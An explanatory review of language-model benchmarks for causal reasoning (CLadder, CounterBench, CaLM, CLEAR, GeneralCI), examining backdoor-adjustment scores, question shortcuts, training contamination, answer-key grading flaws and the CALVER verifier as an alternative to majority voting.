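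How much CausalCoT helped seems to have depended on the model and the questions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 models scored 64.8% on CLadder's counterfactual questions with the prompt and 64.2% without it. On their own set of counterfactual questions, the same prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 52.8% to 75.8%. Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, and this serves much of the same purpose as CausalCoT. Clarke and colleagues found that switching it on raised GPT-5.2's overall CLadder score from 76.3% to 91.7%.

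### Scores on the backdoor items

Only 74 of Clarke and colleagues' 9,866 questions are backdoor items, because the generator soon produces repeats of this type. Most other types have 1,200 questions each. The table gives the number of right answers that each percentage implies, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Right answers out of 74 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 | 40.5% | 30–52% |
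| GPT-4 | 28 | 37.8% | 28–49% |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 35.1% | 25–46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 62.2% | 51–72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60 | 81.1% | 71–88% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 69 | 93.2% | 85–97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32 | 43.2% | 33–55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 94.6% | 87–98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning mode | probably 70 | 92.4% | 87–98% |

No whole number of right answers out of 74 gives the 92.4% in the last row. That figure is exactly the midpoint of the confidence interval for 70 out of 74, so the paper probably prints the midpoint in place of the score. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in both modes, and the apparent drop of two points is an error in the table.

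The intervals are wide, and they may still be too narrow because they treat the 74 items as independent. Many of the items presumably share a graph or a story, and a model that misreads one graph is likely to miss every item built on it. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 93% and 95% could easily be.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse than chance, and Clarke and colleagues don't explain why. Bad luck is possible for GPT-4, since a model that guessed would get 28 or fewer right about 2% of the time and the paper tests many models. Luck is less plausible for GPT-4o, because guessing would produce a score as low as its score less than 1% of the time. Giving the same answer to every question is not a good explanation either, because that would produce a score of 50% if half the right answers were yes. Two small open models, Llama 3.1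 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, scored exactly 50.0%. Unless it was unlucky, a model that scored well below 50% must have responded to something in the questions and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

One possible explanation is a habit of always adjusting. Introductory accounts of confounding mostly warn against failing to adjust, and a model could have learned the warning without the exceptions. Such a model would be correct only on items where the case-by-case method is right. If there were 26 of these among the 74 items, it would score 35.1%, the same as GPT-4o. A model that never adjusted would then score 64.9%, close to GPT-4.1's 62.2%, so the improvement between those two models could come from replacing one fixed habit with another. This is a guess, since Clarke and colleagues don't report how many items favour each method, but anyone with the model's answers could check it by sorting them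 according to the graph. Both methods may also work for some items' graphs, which would make the official answer partly a matter of convention.

A model that always chose the same method could score 94.6% only if nearly all the items favoured that method, and the older models' scores would then be hard to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94.6%, must therefore be distinguishing the two kinds of item somehow. The related model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 43.2%, which gives no evidence that it distinguishes them.

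### Shortcuts in the questions

A model might tell items apart by a shortcut, a surface pattern in the questions that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Two early checks found little sign of shortcuts in CLadder. Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with invented words, and Clarke and colleagues report that the models' scores hardly changed. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers in 19 benchmarks from the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in each question. In 9 of the benchmarks, the classifiers beat guessing by a margin equivalent to at least 60% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test. Clarke and colleagues cite CLadder as one of the benchmarks that showed the least sign of shortcuts.

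Clarke and colleagues then read the generator's code and found patterns that a search of this kind can easily miss. Many questions about the average treatment effect give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment increases the chance of the outcome. Comparing those two numbers and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even in some questions with as many as seven probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifiers add up a weight for each word or word pair, so they can't compare the two numbers or reverse the result when "increase" becomes "decrease". Replacing the nouns with invented ones doesn't remove the pattern, because the numbers stay the same.

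Comparing the two probabilities is, however, the correct method when the graph has no backdoor path. It is a problem only in questions that call for adjustment but where the first two numbers give the right answer without it.

A second pattern is that, in CLadder's "easy" questions, the direction of each effect is consistent across all 37 stories with ordinary words. A model that recognises the story can therefore often guess the answer without reading the numbers. The "hard" questions reverse those directions, so a model that relied on the story alone would do well on the easy set and badly on the hard one. Clarke and colleagues' own figures show no such difference, since GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard one.

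The collider items have the simplest pattern. In these, treatment and outcome both affect a third variable and have no effect on each other. The right answer is always no if the question asks whether the treatment affects the outcome, and always yes if it asks whether the treatment does *not* affect it. A model can therefore get every item right by checking for the word "not", without using the causal structure. Each question also includes a correlation, which the generator computes but correctly doesn't use to determine the answer, since a correlation among cases with the same value of a collider is no evidence of an effect.

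To find out how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier in which many decision trees vote on the answer. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first was larger than the second, and whether certain phrases appeared. After training on nine tenths of the questions, it got 87% of the rest right, about as many as current language models do.

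| Question type | Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning mode | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 1,200 | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 432 | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 960 | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 74 | 62.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| All ten types | 9,866 | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

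The random forest proves that most of CLadder is solvable without causal reasoning. It doesn't prove that language models solve it that way, and the results by question type suggest that they often don't. On deterministic counterfactuals, where a model has to follow a set of fixed rules to see what would have happened, the random forest did no better than guessing and both language models got over 93%. On collider items, where the shortcut works perfectly, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% in reasoning mode and GPT-5.2 got 58.6%. If these models had absorbed the generator's patterns, one would expect them to have learned the easiest one first. (Their collider scores are not good news for causal reasoning either, since a model that understood colliders would also get these items right.)

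The shortcut explanation is weakest for the backdoor items. They can be answered without any numbers, so comparing two probabilities doesn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol got 70 of the 74 right. The random forest got 46, and a second version that used a language model's numerical summary of the text got 29. The main reservation is that the random forest had fewer than 70 backdoor items to learn from in each round of training. A classifier trained on thousands might find a pattern, and a language model could have learned the same pattern from published questions. This reservation doesn't apply to the deterministic counterfactuals, because the classifier had more than 850 of them to learn from and still found nothing useful.

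### Exposure to CLadder in training

Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the high scores is that models saw CLadder questions during training and learned the generator's patterns. The questions have been online since at least 23 December 2023, when someone uploaded the files to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, according to the commit history of its *CLadder* (2023) page. Many other copies are also online. Clarke and colleagues also mention a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to. Generating new questions protects against memorised answers, but it doesn't help if a model has learned how the generator works.

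Clarke and colleagues show that this kind of learning is easy. They took four open models that had probably seen little or no CLadder data, with starting scores between 52% and 64%, and trained them on published questions and answers. After 2,000 examples, each model got more than 80% of the newly generated questions right, and after 16,000, each got more than 94%. The training rewarded only the final answer, with no explanation of how to reach it. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign of superficial learning. They may be right, but the experiment can't show whether the models learned a general rule, a shortcut or a mixture of both. Other studies that train models on synthetic causal questions face the same ambiguity.

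Scores on CLadder have risen steadily with models' release dates. Either exposure to CLadder in training or better reasoning would produce that trend, but some details fit exposure poorly. The version of GPT-4 that scored 71.0% dates from June 2023, six months before CLadder was uploaded to Hugging Face. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 70.6%, although CLadder had by then been public for almost a year (GPT-4o's training data may have ended earlier). Reasoning mode also makes a large difference, even though a model should have had much the same exposure with or without it. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 74.9% to 99.1% on questions about overall probabilities, and from 66.6% to 94.1% on questions about correlations. Those questions need arithmetic, which is easier when the steps are written out. It is less clear why writing out steps would help a model recall a surface pattern, though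 a model could use the extra steps for that too.

### Removing parts of the question

Clarke and colleagues also tested models on questions from which they had removed only the description of the graph, only the opening statement about the self-contained world, or both. Nobody can strictly derive a causal effect without this information, yet the overall scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

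But a model may not need the description if it can guess the graph from the story. A reader who learns that a question is about age, vaccination and hospital admission doesn't need to be told that vaccination has no effect on age. The numbers can also provide clues. If a question gives recovery rates separately for severe and mild cases, along with the share of each, it is almost obvious what to adjust for. Analysts also use background knowledge to fill gaps when they draw a graph. Removing the graph from questions with invented words would help distinguish guessing from shortcuts, because the story would give no hint. Clarke and colleagues appear to have used ordinary stories, since they left out the special variations in the original release.

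The overall figure is close to useless for judging the backdoor items, which make up 0.75% of the questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score on them had fallen from 94.6% to 50% without the graph, its overall score would have fallen by about a third of a percentage point, less than the smallest drop in the reported range.

In a harsher test, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them from each question. They expected scores to fall to 50%, but models still scored 61% to 71%.

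The expectation was too strict where only one number was missing. Suppose a question asks whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery, and gives a recovery rate of 80% with treatment but no rate without it. The unknown rate is more likely to be below 80% than above it, so "yes" is a sensible guess. If the two rates were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, someone who always guessed this way would be right 75% of the time, which is higher than scores of 61% to 71%.

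Removing all the numbers is a better test, but some question types don't need them. Backdoor, collider and deterministic counterfactual questions make up 15% of the dataset. If the averages include them, a model that got 90% of these right and guessed on everything else would score about 6 points above chance. With the numbers removed, most models scored at least 5 points higher than that, so they gained the extra points in some other way, such as guessing that a medicine in a story probably works. This part of the audit therefore shows that models get some of their score on CLadder's numerical questions without causal reasoning.

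The most striking experiment removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Clarke and colleagues ran each original question 100 times on GPT-5.2, then ran it 100 times with each possible deletion. On one question the model was always right until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different nouns it was right only 8% of the time, and any of several trivial deletions raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. Changes like these would not affect a person who knew how to solve the problem. However, the questions were of the marginal type, which *Caliper* places on the lowest rung of the ladder because it asks only for the overall probability of an outcome. Answering them requires a weighted average but no causal judgement. The model also seems to have answered without its reasoning mode, which gets 99.1% on this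 type. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 is erratic when it has to do arithmetic without writing it down. The same method could test whether its answers to backdoor items are equally fragile.

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, had earlier tested models on CLadder questions with added information. Adding an assumption that contradicted something in the original question lowered accuracy by about 20%, more than adding irrelevant information did. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Phi families, and all were older than the ones that now score above 90%. A contradictory assumption also makes a question harder, so even a model that reasons well would normally lose some accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues found that altered questions remained harder even when the number of steps was the same, but they didn't check this for CLadder.

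### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

A model that has learned to reason about causes should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested models on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions that Chen and colleagues wrote using invented words for the variables. Every commercial model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in reasoning mode scored 52.1%. They conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise.

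Each CounterBench question lists a chain of between five and nine events and asks whether the last would occur if an earlier one had not. "Nuv causes Druk" means that Druk happens if and only if Nuv does. "Together cause" means that both events are necessary, and some rules contain "or" or "not". In one example, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through several more events to Wrox. Wrox would still occur without Nuv, because Druk would not happen, so Plog would, and Plog leads to Wrox. Assuming that an effect disappears with its cause leads to the wrong answer, "no", and Chen and colleagues print two model responses that give it.

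Exactly half of the right answers are yes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and a small Gemini model gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, scoring 50.0% in each. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers and don't report how often the models said yes. Scores so close to 50%, from models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest that many of the models may have been repeating the same answer.

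The same models can do much better with different instructions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% with CausalCoT and 89.4% with their own prompt, CoIn. DeepSeek-V3 went from 51.9% to 91.8%. CoIn includes worked examples and tells the model to describe each rule in terms of "and", "or" and "not", work forward one event at a time, and then check the result. The two doctoral students who provided the human score of 97.75% had practice examples and written guidelines beforehand. So a score near 50% with a plain prompt is weak evidence that a model can't follow the rules.

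The short prompt can't fully explain these scores, though, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored close to 50% in reasoning mode, where they had room to work. Yet both got about 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which use the same kind of rule in much the same words. CounterBench's chains are longer, and Chen and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of events rises, but longer chains should reduce accuracy without bringing it down to chance, especially on questions that GPT-4o answers well with guidance. A different reading of "causes", or a problem with the prompt or the scoring, seems more likely to me than a complete inability to reason about an unfamiliar set of questions. Counting the models' yes and no answers would be a good first check.

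The random forest's results give another reason to doubt the comparison. Using only surface features, it scored 79.1% on CounterBench, well above every commercial model Clarke and colleagues tested. The four open models they trained on 4,000 CLadder questions scored between 59% and 72%. CounterBench evidently has shortcuts too, and they overlap with CLadder's. Clarke and colleagues infer that the commercial models don't rely on the features the random forest uses. That inference is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their main hypothesis, because a model that had learned CLadder's surface patterns should have benefited from them on CounterBench.

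CounterBench also has 200 "backdoor" questions, in which one event causes both the treatment and a later event on the way to the outcome. GPT-4o scored 54.0% on these with a plain prompt and 76.5% with CoIn, its lowest CoIn score in any category. Despite the name, these questions don't test the backdoor criterion. The rules determine every event, so there is no misleading association to remove, and the model never has to choose what to adjust for.

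## CaLM, CLEAR and GeneralCI: finding an adjustment set in a given graph

In CLadder's backdoor items, the model only has to decide whether to adjust for one named variable. Three more demanding tests from 2024 give the model a whole causal graph as a list of arrows, and it has to choose a valid adjustment set or find one itself. The scores are mainly of historical interest because the models tested are now old and some of the grading is unreliable, but the tests help show where the task is hard.

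*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced CaLM, a collection of 126,334 causal questions of many kinds. *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,808 questions about graphs, of which 132 are about adjustment sets. *Do LLMs Have the Generalization Ability in Conducting Causal Inference?* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced GeneralCI, which uses random graphs and invented variable names such as "gpzfmaab" so that a model can't rely on facts about the variables from its training data.

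| Test | What the model has to do | Variables per graph | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | Choose one of three sets | 5 in the published example | 28, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 |
| CLEAR | Find a set, choose one, judge one, or decide whether any exists | 4 to 9 | 6, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro |
| GeneralCI | Name a set | 5, 6, 10 or 12 | 5, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

### One question worked through

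The graph in CaLM's published example has seven arrows: A → B, A → C, A → E, B → C, B → D, B → E and D → E. The model must choose which of A, B or C is the minimal set that satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of D on E. Applying the full criterion would take four steps.

1. **Find the effects of D.** The only one is E, so A, B and C are all allowed. CaLM has separate questions about whether one variable is a direct or indirect cause of another, and GPT-4 got 91.2% of them right. (A model that always said yes would have got 72.4%.)
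2. **List the backdoor paths.** The only arrow into D comes from B, so every backdoor path starts with D ← B. There are three: D ← B → E, D ← B ← A → E, and D ← B → C ← A → E. On CLEAR's questions about recognising and counting backdoor paths, GPT-4 scored 44.4%.
3. **Decide which paths are open.** The first two are open. The third is blocked, because C is a collider on it. GPT-4 scored 43.1% on CLEAR's questions about blocked paths.
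4. **Choose a set that blocks them all.** B is the middle of a fork or chain on all three paths, so adjusting for B is enough. Adjusting for A leaves D ← B → E open. Adjusting for C leaves the first two paths open and opens the third as well.

The most plausible wrong answer is probably A. It affects D through B and also affects E directly, so it is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A model that stopped at the first common cause it found would choose A.

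A model could also choose the right answer, B, without tracing a single path, because B is the only direct cause of D and adjusting for all the direct causes of a treatment is enough. Choosing B this way would not show that the model understands forks and colliders.

The answer to this question depends on the word "minimal", because every set that contains B is valid: {B}, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The minimal set is {B} and the maximal one is {A, B, C}. CaLM asks about minimal sets, maximal sets and a mixture of the two.

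### Whole sets and single steps

Chen and colleagues ran every CaLM question with nine different prompts. Averaged over the prompts, GPT-4 chose the right set 82.3% of the time for minimal sets, 74.4% for maximal sets and 78.4% for the mixture. Guessing would get 33.3% on each. The runner-up, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, scored 69.1%, 48.4% and 53.3%. Most other models showed no sign of being able to do the task. The median score across all combinations of model and prompt was between 29% and 32% on each kind of question, slightly below chance. Blank or garbled answers could explain the shortfall, since CaLM's list of common errors includes empty responses, repetition and failure to follow instructions.

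GPT-4 did worst on maximal sets, which is odd because finding one takes only the first of the four steps when a graph has no hidden common causes. The maximal set is then everything except the treatment, the outcome and the effects of the treatment. One possible reason is that small errors add up. The example requires three judgements about whether a variable is an effect of D. If a model gets each one right 91.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only 76% of the time.

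CaLM also includes 227 backdoor items from the first release of CLadder, and GPT-4 averaged only 51.2% on those. Two much older OpenAI models, babbage and davinci, averaged 50.0%, the same as guessing. The CLadder graphs are small, so GPT-4 probably had less trouble following the arrows than recognising that the backdoor criterion was relevant. CaLM's own questions name the criterion, while CLadder's only describe two ways of comparing cases, so GPT-4 may have been able to use the criterion only when told to. CaLM's multiple-choice questions may also have been easier than they look, if choosing a direct cause of the treatment was often enough to answer them correctly.

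CLEAR should be better at showing which step is difficult, because it tests the steps separately on graphs of the same kind. But its scores are hard to compare because each task mixes question formats differently. The two scores in the worked example, 44.4% and 43.1%, are close, and each is consistent with a set of 72 closed questions. A third of the backdoor-path questions ask for the number of such paths, which is hard to guess, whereas all the blocked-path questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice. If the multiple-choice questions had three or four options, guessing would score about 38–42% on blocked paths and perhaps 25–30% on backdoor paths. GPT-4 could therefore recognise some backdoor paths, but there is little sign that it could tell which paths were blocked.

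Chen and colleagues also checked whether models did better on simpler tasks than on the tasks that depend on them, using yes-or-no questions about forks, chains and colliders, then backdoor paths, then adjustment sets. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 showed the expected order, with scores falling or staying level as the tasks became more advanced. The researchers suggest that the other models may have relied on spurious patterns. That may be true, but chance alone could easily change the order, because each task had only 24 questions, so one answer changes a score by four points and the standard error is about ten.

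Question format also affected scores within a task. Across CLEAR, models did best on yes-or-no questions and on questions about whether something exists, and did worse when they had to produce an answer. The gap between the best and worst formats was more than 35 percentage points for Gemini Pro and two of the open models. Guessing explains part of the gap, because it scores 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on an open one. Of the 132 adjustment-set questions, 72 are open questions that ask for one valid, minimal or maximal set.

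Twelve more questions ask whether a valid set exists. If a graph has no hidden common causes, the answer is always yes unless the outcome directly causes the treatment, so a model could do well by always answering yes. The question is harder for CLEAR graphs with two-headed arrows, which represent hidden common causes. A related CaLM task is to decide whether an effect can be calculated from the observed data by any method. The highest score for any combination of model and prompt was 59.0%, from GPT-4 with three worked examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

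### Supplying the definitions

A model that can follow arrows might still fail at these steps because it lacks a definition of "backdoor path" or "blocked". To test this, Chen and colleagues put the relevant definition before the question in seven of CLEAR's tasks. The table gives the results for the two tasks most relevant here.

| Model | Backdoor paths, question only | With definition | Blocked paths, question only | With definition |
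|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 62.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.6% | 31.9% | 26.4% | 44.4% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 27.8% | 48.6% | 44.4% | 40.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 31.9% | 31.9% | 45.8% | 36.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 43.1% | 37.5% | 40.3% | 37.5% |
| InternLM2-Math 20B | 29.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% | 18.1% |

The definitions helped GPT-4 on both tasks. If each score is out of 72, its total rose from 63 to 86 correct answers out of 144, which is unlikely to be due to chance. So some of its mistakes came from not recalling or using the definition. Even when given the definition of a backdoor path, which is only a sentence or two long, it got more than a third of those questions wrong, so it must also have had trouble applying the definition.

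A definition was as likely to lower the weaker models' scores as to raise them. InternLM2-Math fell to 18.1% on both tasks, well below chance on blocked paths. Gemini Pro gained nothing from the definition of a backdoor path, but three worked examples raised its score from 31.9% to 52.8%. It apparently learned more easily from examples than from a stated rule. The seven tasks did not include backdoor adjustment sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether stating the whole criterion would help a model choose one.

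### Five models with the same score

GeneralCI's results on backdoor adjustment look much worse. Wang and colleagues tested five models with seven prompts each, and every average accuracy fell between 23% and 29%. Worked examples, step-by-step instructions and a reminder to check that every backdoor path was blocked made almost no difference. Accuracy was 33% to 44% on graphs with five or six variables and 9% to 19% on graphs with ten or twelve.

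The models' scores are also suspiciously similar. The next table compares them with scores on another GeneralCI task, which uses the same graphs and asks for every causal path from treatment to outcome. All figures are for the plain question without examples.

| Model | Causal paths, 5 variables | Causal paths, 12 variables | Adjustment sets, 5 variables | Adjustment sets, 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
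| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.8% | 3.8% | 32.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 17.7% | 35.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.3% | 17.0% | 33.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.6% | 27.5% | 33.3% | 11.8% |

On the largest graphs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about thirteen times as likely as GPT-3.5 Turbo to list the causal paths correctly, yet the two did equally well on adjustment sets. If the adjustment-set questions measured skill with graphs, the two models would normally score differently. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have not mastered backdoor adjustment, but the scores may reflect the questions and the grading more than the models' ability.

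The way the graphs are built makes the low scores on small ones even harder to explain. GeneralCI arranges variables in tiers, with arrows running only from earlier tiers to later ones. In the main experiment, the treatment comes from the second tier. The graphs with five or six variables have one variable in each tier, so only one variable comes before the treatment. Adjusting for that variable is always valid, since every backdoor path passes through it and it is not an effect of anything. Under Pearl's criterion, a model that always named the first variable would score 100% on these graphs, but the best score in the paper is 44%.

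Some indirect evidence suggests that the grading was at fault, though the models may have given bad answers, for example by adding mediators to the set. Wang and colleagues noticed that scores sometimes rose slightly from five variables to six, and explained that the extra variable makes a backdoor path less likely. They also found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell as they added arrows to graphs of the same size. Both results would follow if the models' answers usually matched the answer key when there was no backdoor path and rarely matched it when there was one. Every model's score would then be close to the share of questions without a backdoor path, whatever its ability. This is a guess, but sorting the released questions by whether they contain a backdoor path would test it.

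Models score lower on larger graphs at least partly because each question has more parts. These graphs have two variables per tier, and the question asks for an adjustment set for each treatment-outcome pair. A model must therefore handle four pairs in one answer, and a single mistake could make it fail the whole question.

Wang and colleagues also added real scientific words to the invented names, as in "theghlfkaab decomposition". Almost all the models then did worse on the other three tasks, presumably because they drew on what they knew about those words, but scores on backdoor adjustment hardly changed. They take this as a further sign that the models didn't understand how to do the task. The scores might also have stayed the same because something other than the models' reasoning determined them.

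### Answer keys that reject valid sets

The example question in Wang and colleagues' paper shows how grading can go wrong. With the invented names shortened to their first letters, the arrows are N → G, G → T, G → V, G → B, T → V, T → B and V → B, and the model has to provide a set that blocks all backdoor paths between G and V. There are no backdoor paths, because the only arrow into G comes from N, which affects nothing else directly. The empty set is therefore valid, and so is {N}, because adjusting for N introduces no bias. GeneralCI grades by exact match, so it can mark a correct answer wrong unless the key lists both sets.

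The wording also allows a wrong answer. T is a mediator between G and V, so it does not belong in an adjustment set, but {T} satisfies the question as worded because there are no backdoor paths to block. The backdoor criterion rules out {T} only because it excludes effects of the treatment, and the paper's description of the task omits that condition. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grading program released with GeneralCI does not enforce it either. An exact-match key can make models look worse than they are, while the missing condition can give them credit for a serious mistake. The published averages don't show which had the larger effect.

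CLEAR's answer list has the first of these problems. Vaidya and colleagues wrote a program that selects among a model's sampled answers by checking them against the graph. In an audited subset, 11 of the 21 valid answers it selected differed from the answer CLEAR lists, so grading against the list would mark those 11 wrong. The original CLEAR scores may not have this problem, because people graded the open questions by hand, but it would affect anyone who reused the questions with an automatic grader.

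A grader can avoid the problem by checking each proposed set against the backdoor criterion instead of a list. Vaidya and colleagues did this for 167 GeneralCI questions about six-variable graphs with confounding. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, to set out its reasoning in a fixed format. The model answered each question eight times, and its most common answer was valid for 53.9% of the questions. GPT-4o had scored between 35% and 41% on six-variable graphs under the original grading. The comparison is rough because the smaller model had special training and eight attempts, but it adds to the suspicion that the original scores were too low.

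Models of Qwen2.5's generation often failed even when the grading allowed for every right answer. Vaidya and colleagues also used 126 of CLEAR's open questions, covering adjustment sets and related tasks, and accepted any answer that was valid for the graph. The first answer was valid 47.1% of the time for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 23.6% of the time for the small trained version.

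### Newer models

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so these later results also describe old models. A brief search found no published scores on any of the three tests for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-4o on CLadder's simpler backdoor items, so it is unwise to assume that the 2024 scores still hold for newer models.

Anyone who repeats these tests has to decide whether the models may run code. A model with a code tool would only have to copy the arrows correctly, identify the treatment and outcome, and call a suitable program. That may be the more useful skill for an analyst's assistant, but a model could score well this way without being able to trace the paths itself. Running the same questions with and without code, and grading both sets of answers by the full criterion, would measure the two abilities separately.

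## CALVER: checking answers when several adjustment sets are valid

Questions with several valid adjustment sets are harder to grade. They also cause problems for self-consistency, or voting, a common way to get better answers from a language model by asking the same question several times and keeping the most frequent answer. Voting relies on correct answers being the same. Vaidya and colleagues point out that when a graph has several valid sets, correct answers may differ, so a single common mistake can get the most votes. In August 2026 they proposed CALVER, a program that tests each answer against the graph, regardless of how often it occurs.

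### How right answers lose a vote

Suppose a model outputs a valid set 60% of the time, divided equally among four sets, and the same invalid set the other 40% of the time. Each valid set then has a probability of 15%, so the invalid set is the most common answer, and collecting more responses makes it more likely to be selected by a vote. A single response is valid 60% of the time, but the answer chosen by a vote among eight responses is valid only about 36% of the time (if ties go to the answer that appeared first). At least one of the eight responses is valid more than 99.9% of the time.

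More generally, let ρ be the probability of a valid answer, let M valid sets share it equally, and let one invalid answer take all the rest. The invalid answer is the most likely one when ρ/M is less than 1 − ρ, which is the same as

M > ρ/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, the right side is 1.5, so two valid sets are enough for the correct answers to lose the vote. With ρ = 0.8, it takes five valid sets, and the diabetes graph has five. A model could answer that question correctly 80% of the time and still lose the vote, because each valid set would get 16% of the votes and the invalid one would get 20%.

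The theorem Vaidya and colleagues prove doesn't require equal shares. If one invalid answer is more likely than any single valid answer, the chance that voting returns a valid answer shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows. Real models probably favour one obvious set and make a variety of mistakes, both of which make voting safer than in the example.

A correct answer can also lose a vote without being split, if the model is wrong often enough. If a model is right only 25% of the time, ρ/(1 − ρ) is one third, so a mistake that makes up more than a third of its wrong answers wins even when there is only one valid set. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made two small models less accurate on most of 198 hard science questions. Each question had one right answer, so splitting can't explain these failures. Most of the models in the CALVER tests were also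 wrong more often than right, so some of CALVER's advantage over voting may not come from split votes.

### The six checks

CALVER requires the model to answer in six labelled parts, and a program checks each part. Vaidya and colleagues give the example of a graph whose arrows are U → X, U → Y, X → M, M → Y and P → Y. U is a confounder, M is a mediator, and P affects only the outcome, so {U} and {U, P} are both valid adjustment sets. If three of eight responses propose {M}, two propose {U}, two propose {U, P} and one proposes no adjustment, voting picks {M}, although half the responses propose a valid set.

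| Part of the response | What the program checks | {U, P} | {M} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | It is readable and matches the graph in use | Pass | Pass |
| Question | It names the right treatment, outcome and task | Pass | Pass |
| Strategy | The proposed set is valid in the graph | Pass | Fail |
| Derivation | It has the right form | Pass | Pass |
| Result | It agrees with the program's own calculation | Pass | Fail |
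| Answer | It follows from the result | Pass | Fail |

The strategy check tests most of the causal reasoning, because it checks the proposed set against both conditions of the backdoor criterion. The set {M} fails both, since M is an effect of X and adjusting for it leaves the path X ← U → Y open. The derivation check is much weaker. It covers only the format of the explanation, so a bad explanation in the right format will pass.

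CALVER gives a response one point for each check it passes and returns the response with the highest score, choosing the earliest if there is a tie. It does not use the answer key. Checking a response takes between 1 and 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

When a question asks whether the average treatment effect exceeds a threshold, the program also recalculates the effect with the adjustment formula. In one test, 585 of 2,376 responses got full marks, but 51 of those were wrong. In 45 of the 51, the effect was so close to the threshold that the permitted rounding error could change the answer. The other six included the treatment itself in the adjustment set, which the standard scoring for these questions did not reject. Vaidya and colleagues prove that once a program rules out both problems, full marks guarantee a right answer, provided that the graph and probabilities are correct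 and positivity holds.

### Results with the graph supplied

The main test uses 126 CLEAR problems that can have more than one valid answer. Eight variants of open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answered each problem eight times in each of three runs. Seven are versions of Qwen2.5, and the eighth is Mistral NeMo, also from 2024. Vaidya and colleagues did not test any frontier models.

| Model | First response | Voting | CALVER |
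|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 23.6% | 31.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on the six-part format | 23.6% | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B, trained with the checker's score as a reward | 27.5% | 33.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen 7B, compressed | 14.0% | 17.7% | 38.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 21.7% | 27.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 41.8% | 45.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 47.1% | 48.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 32B, compressed | 44.4% | 51.6% | 61.9% |

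CALVER beat voting for every variant, and it kept improving with more responses after voting had plateaued. For the 7B model trained on the format, doubling the number of responses from 16 to 32 raised CALVER from 51.6% to 57.9% but left voting at 32.5%.

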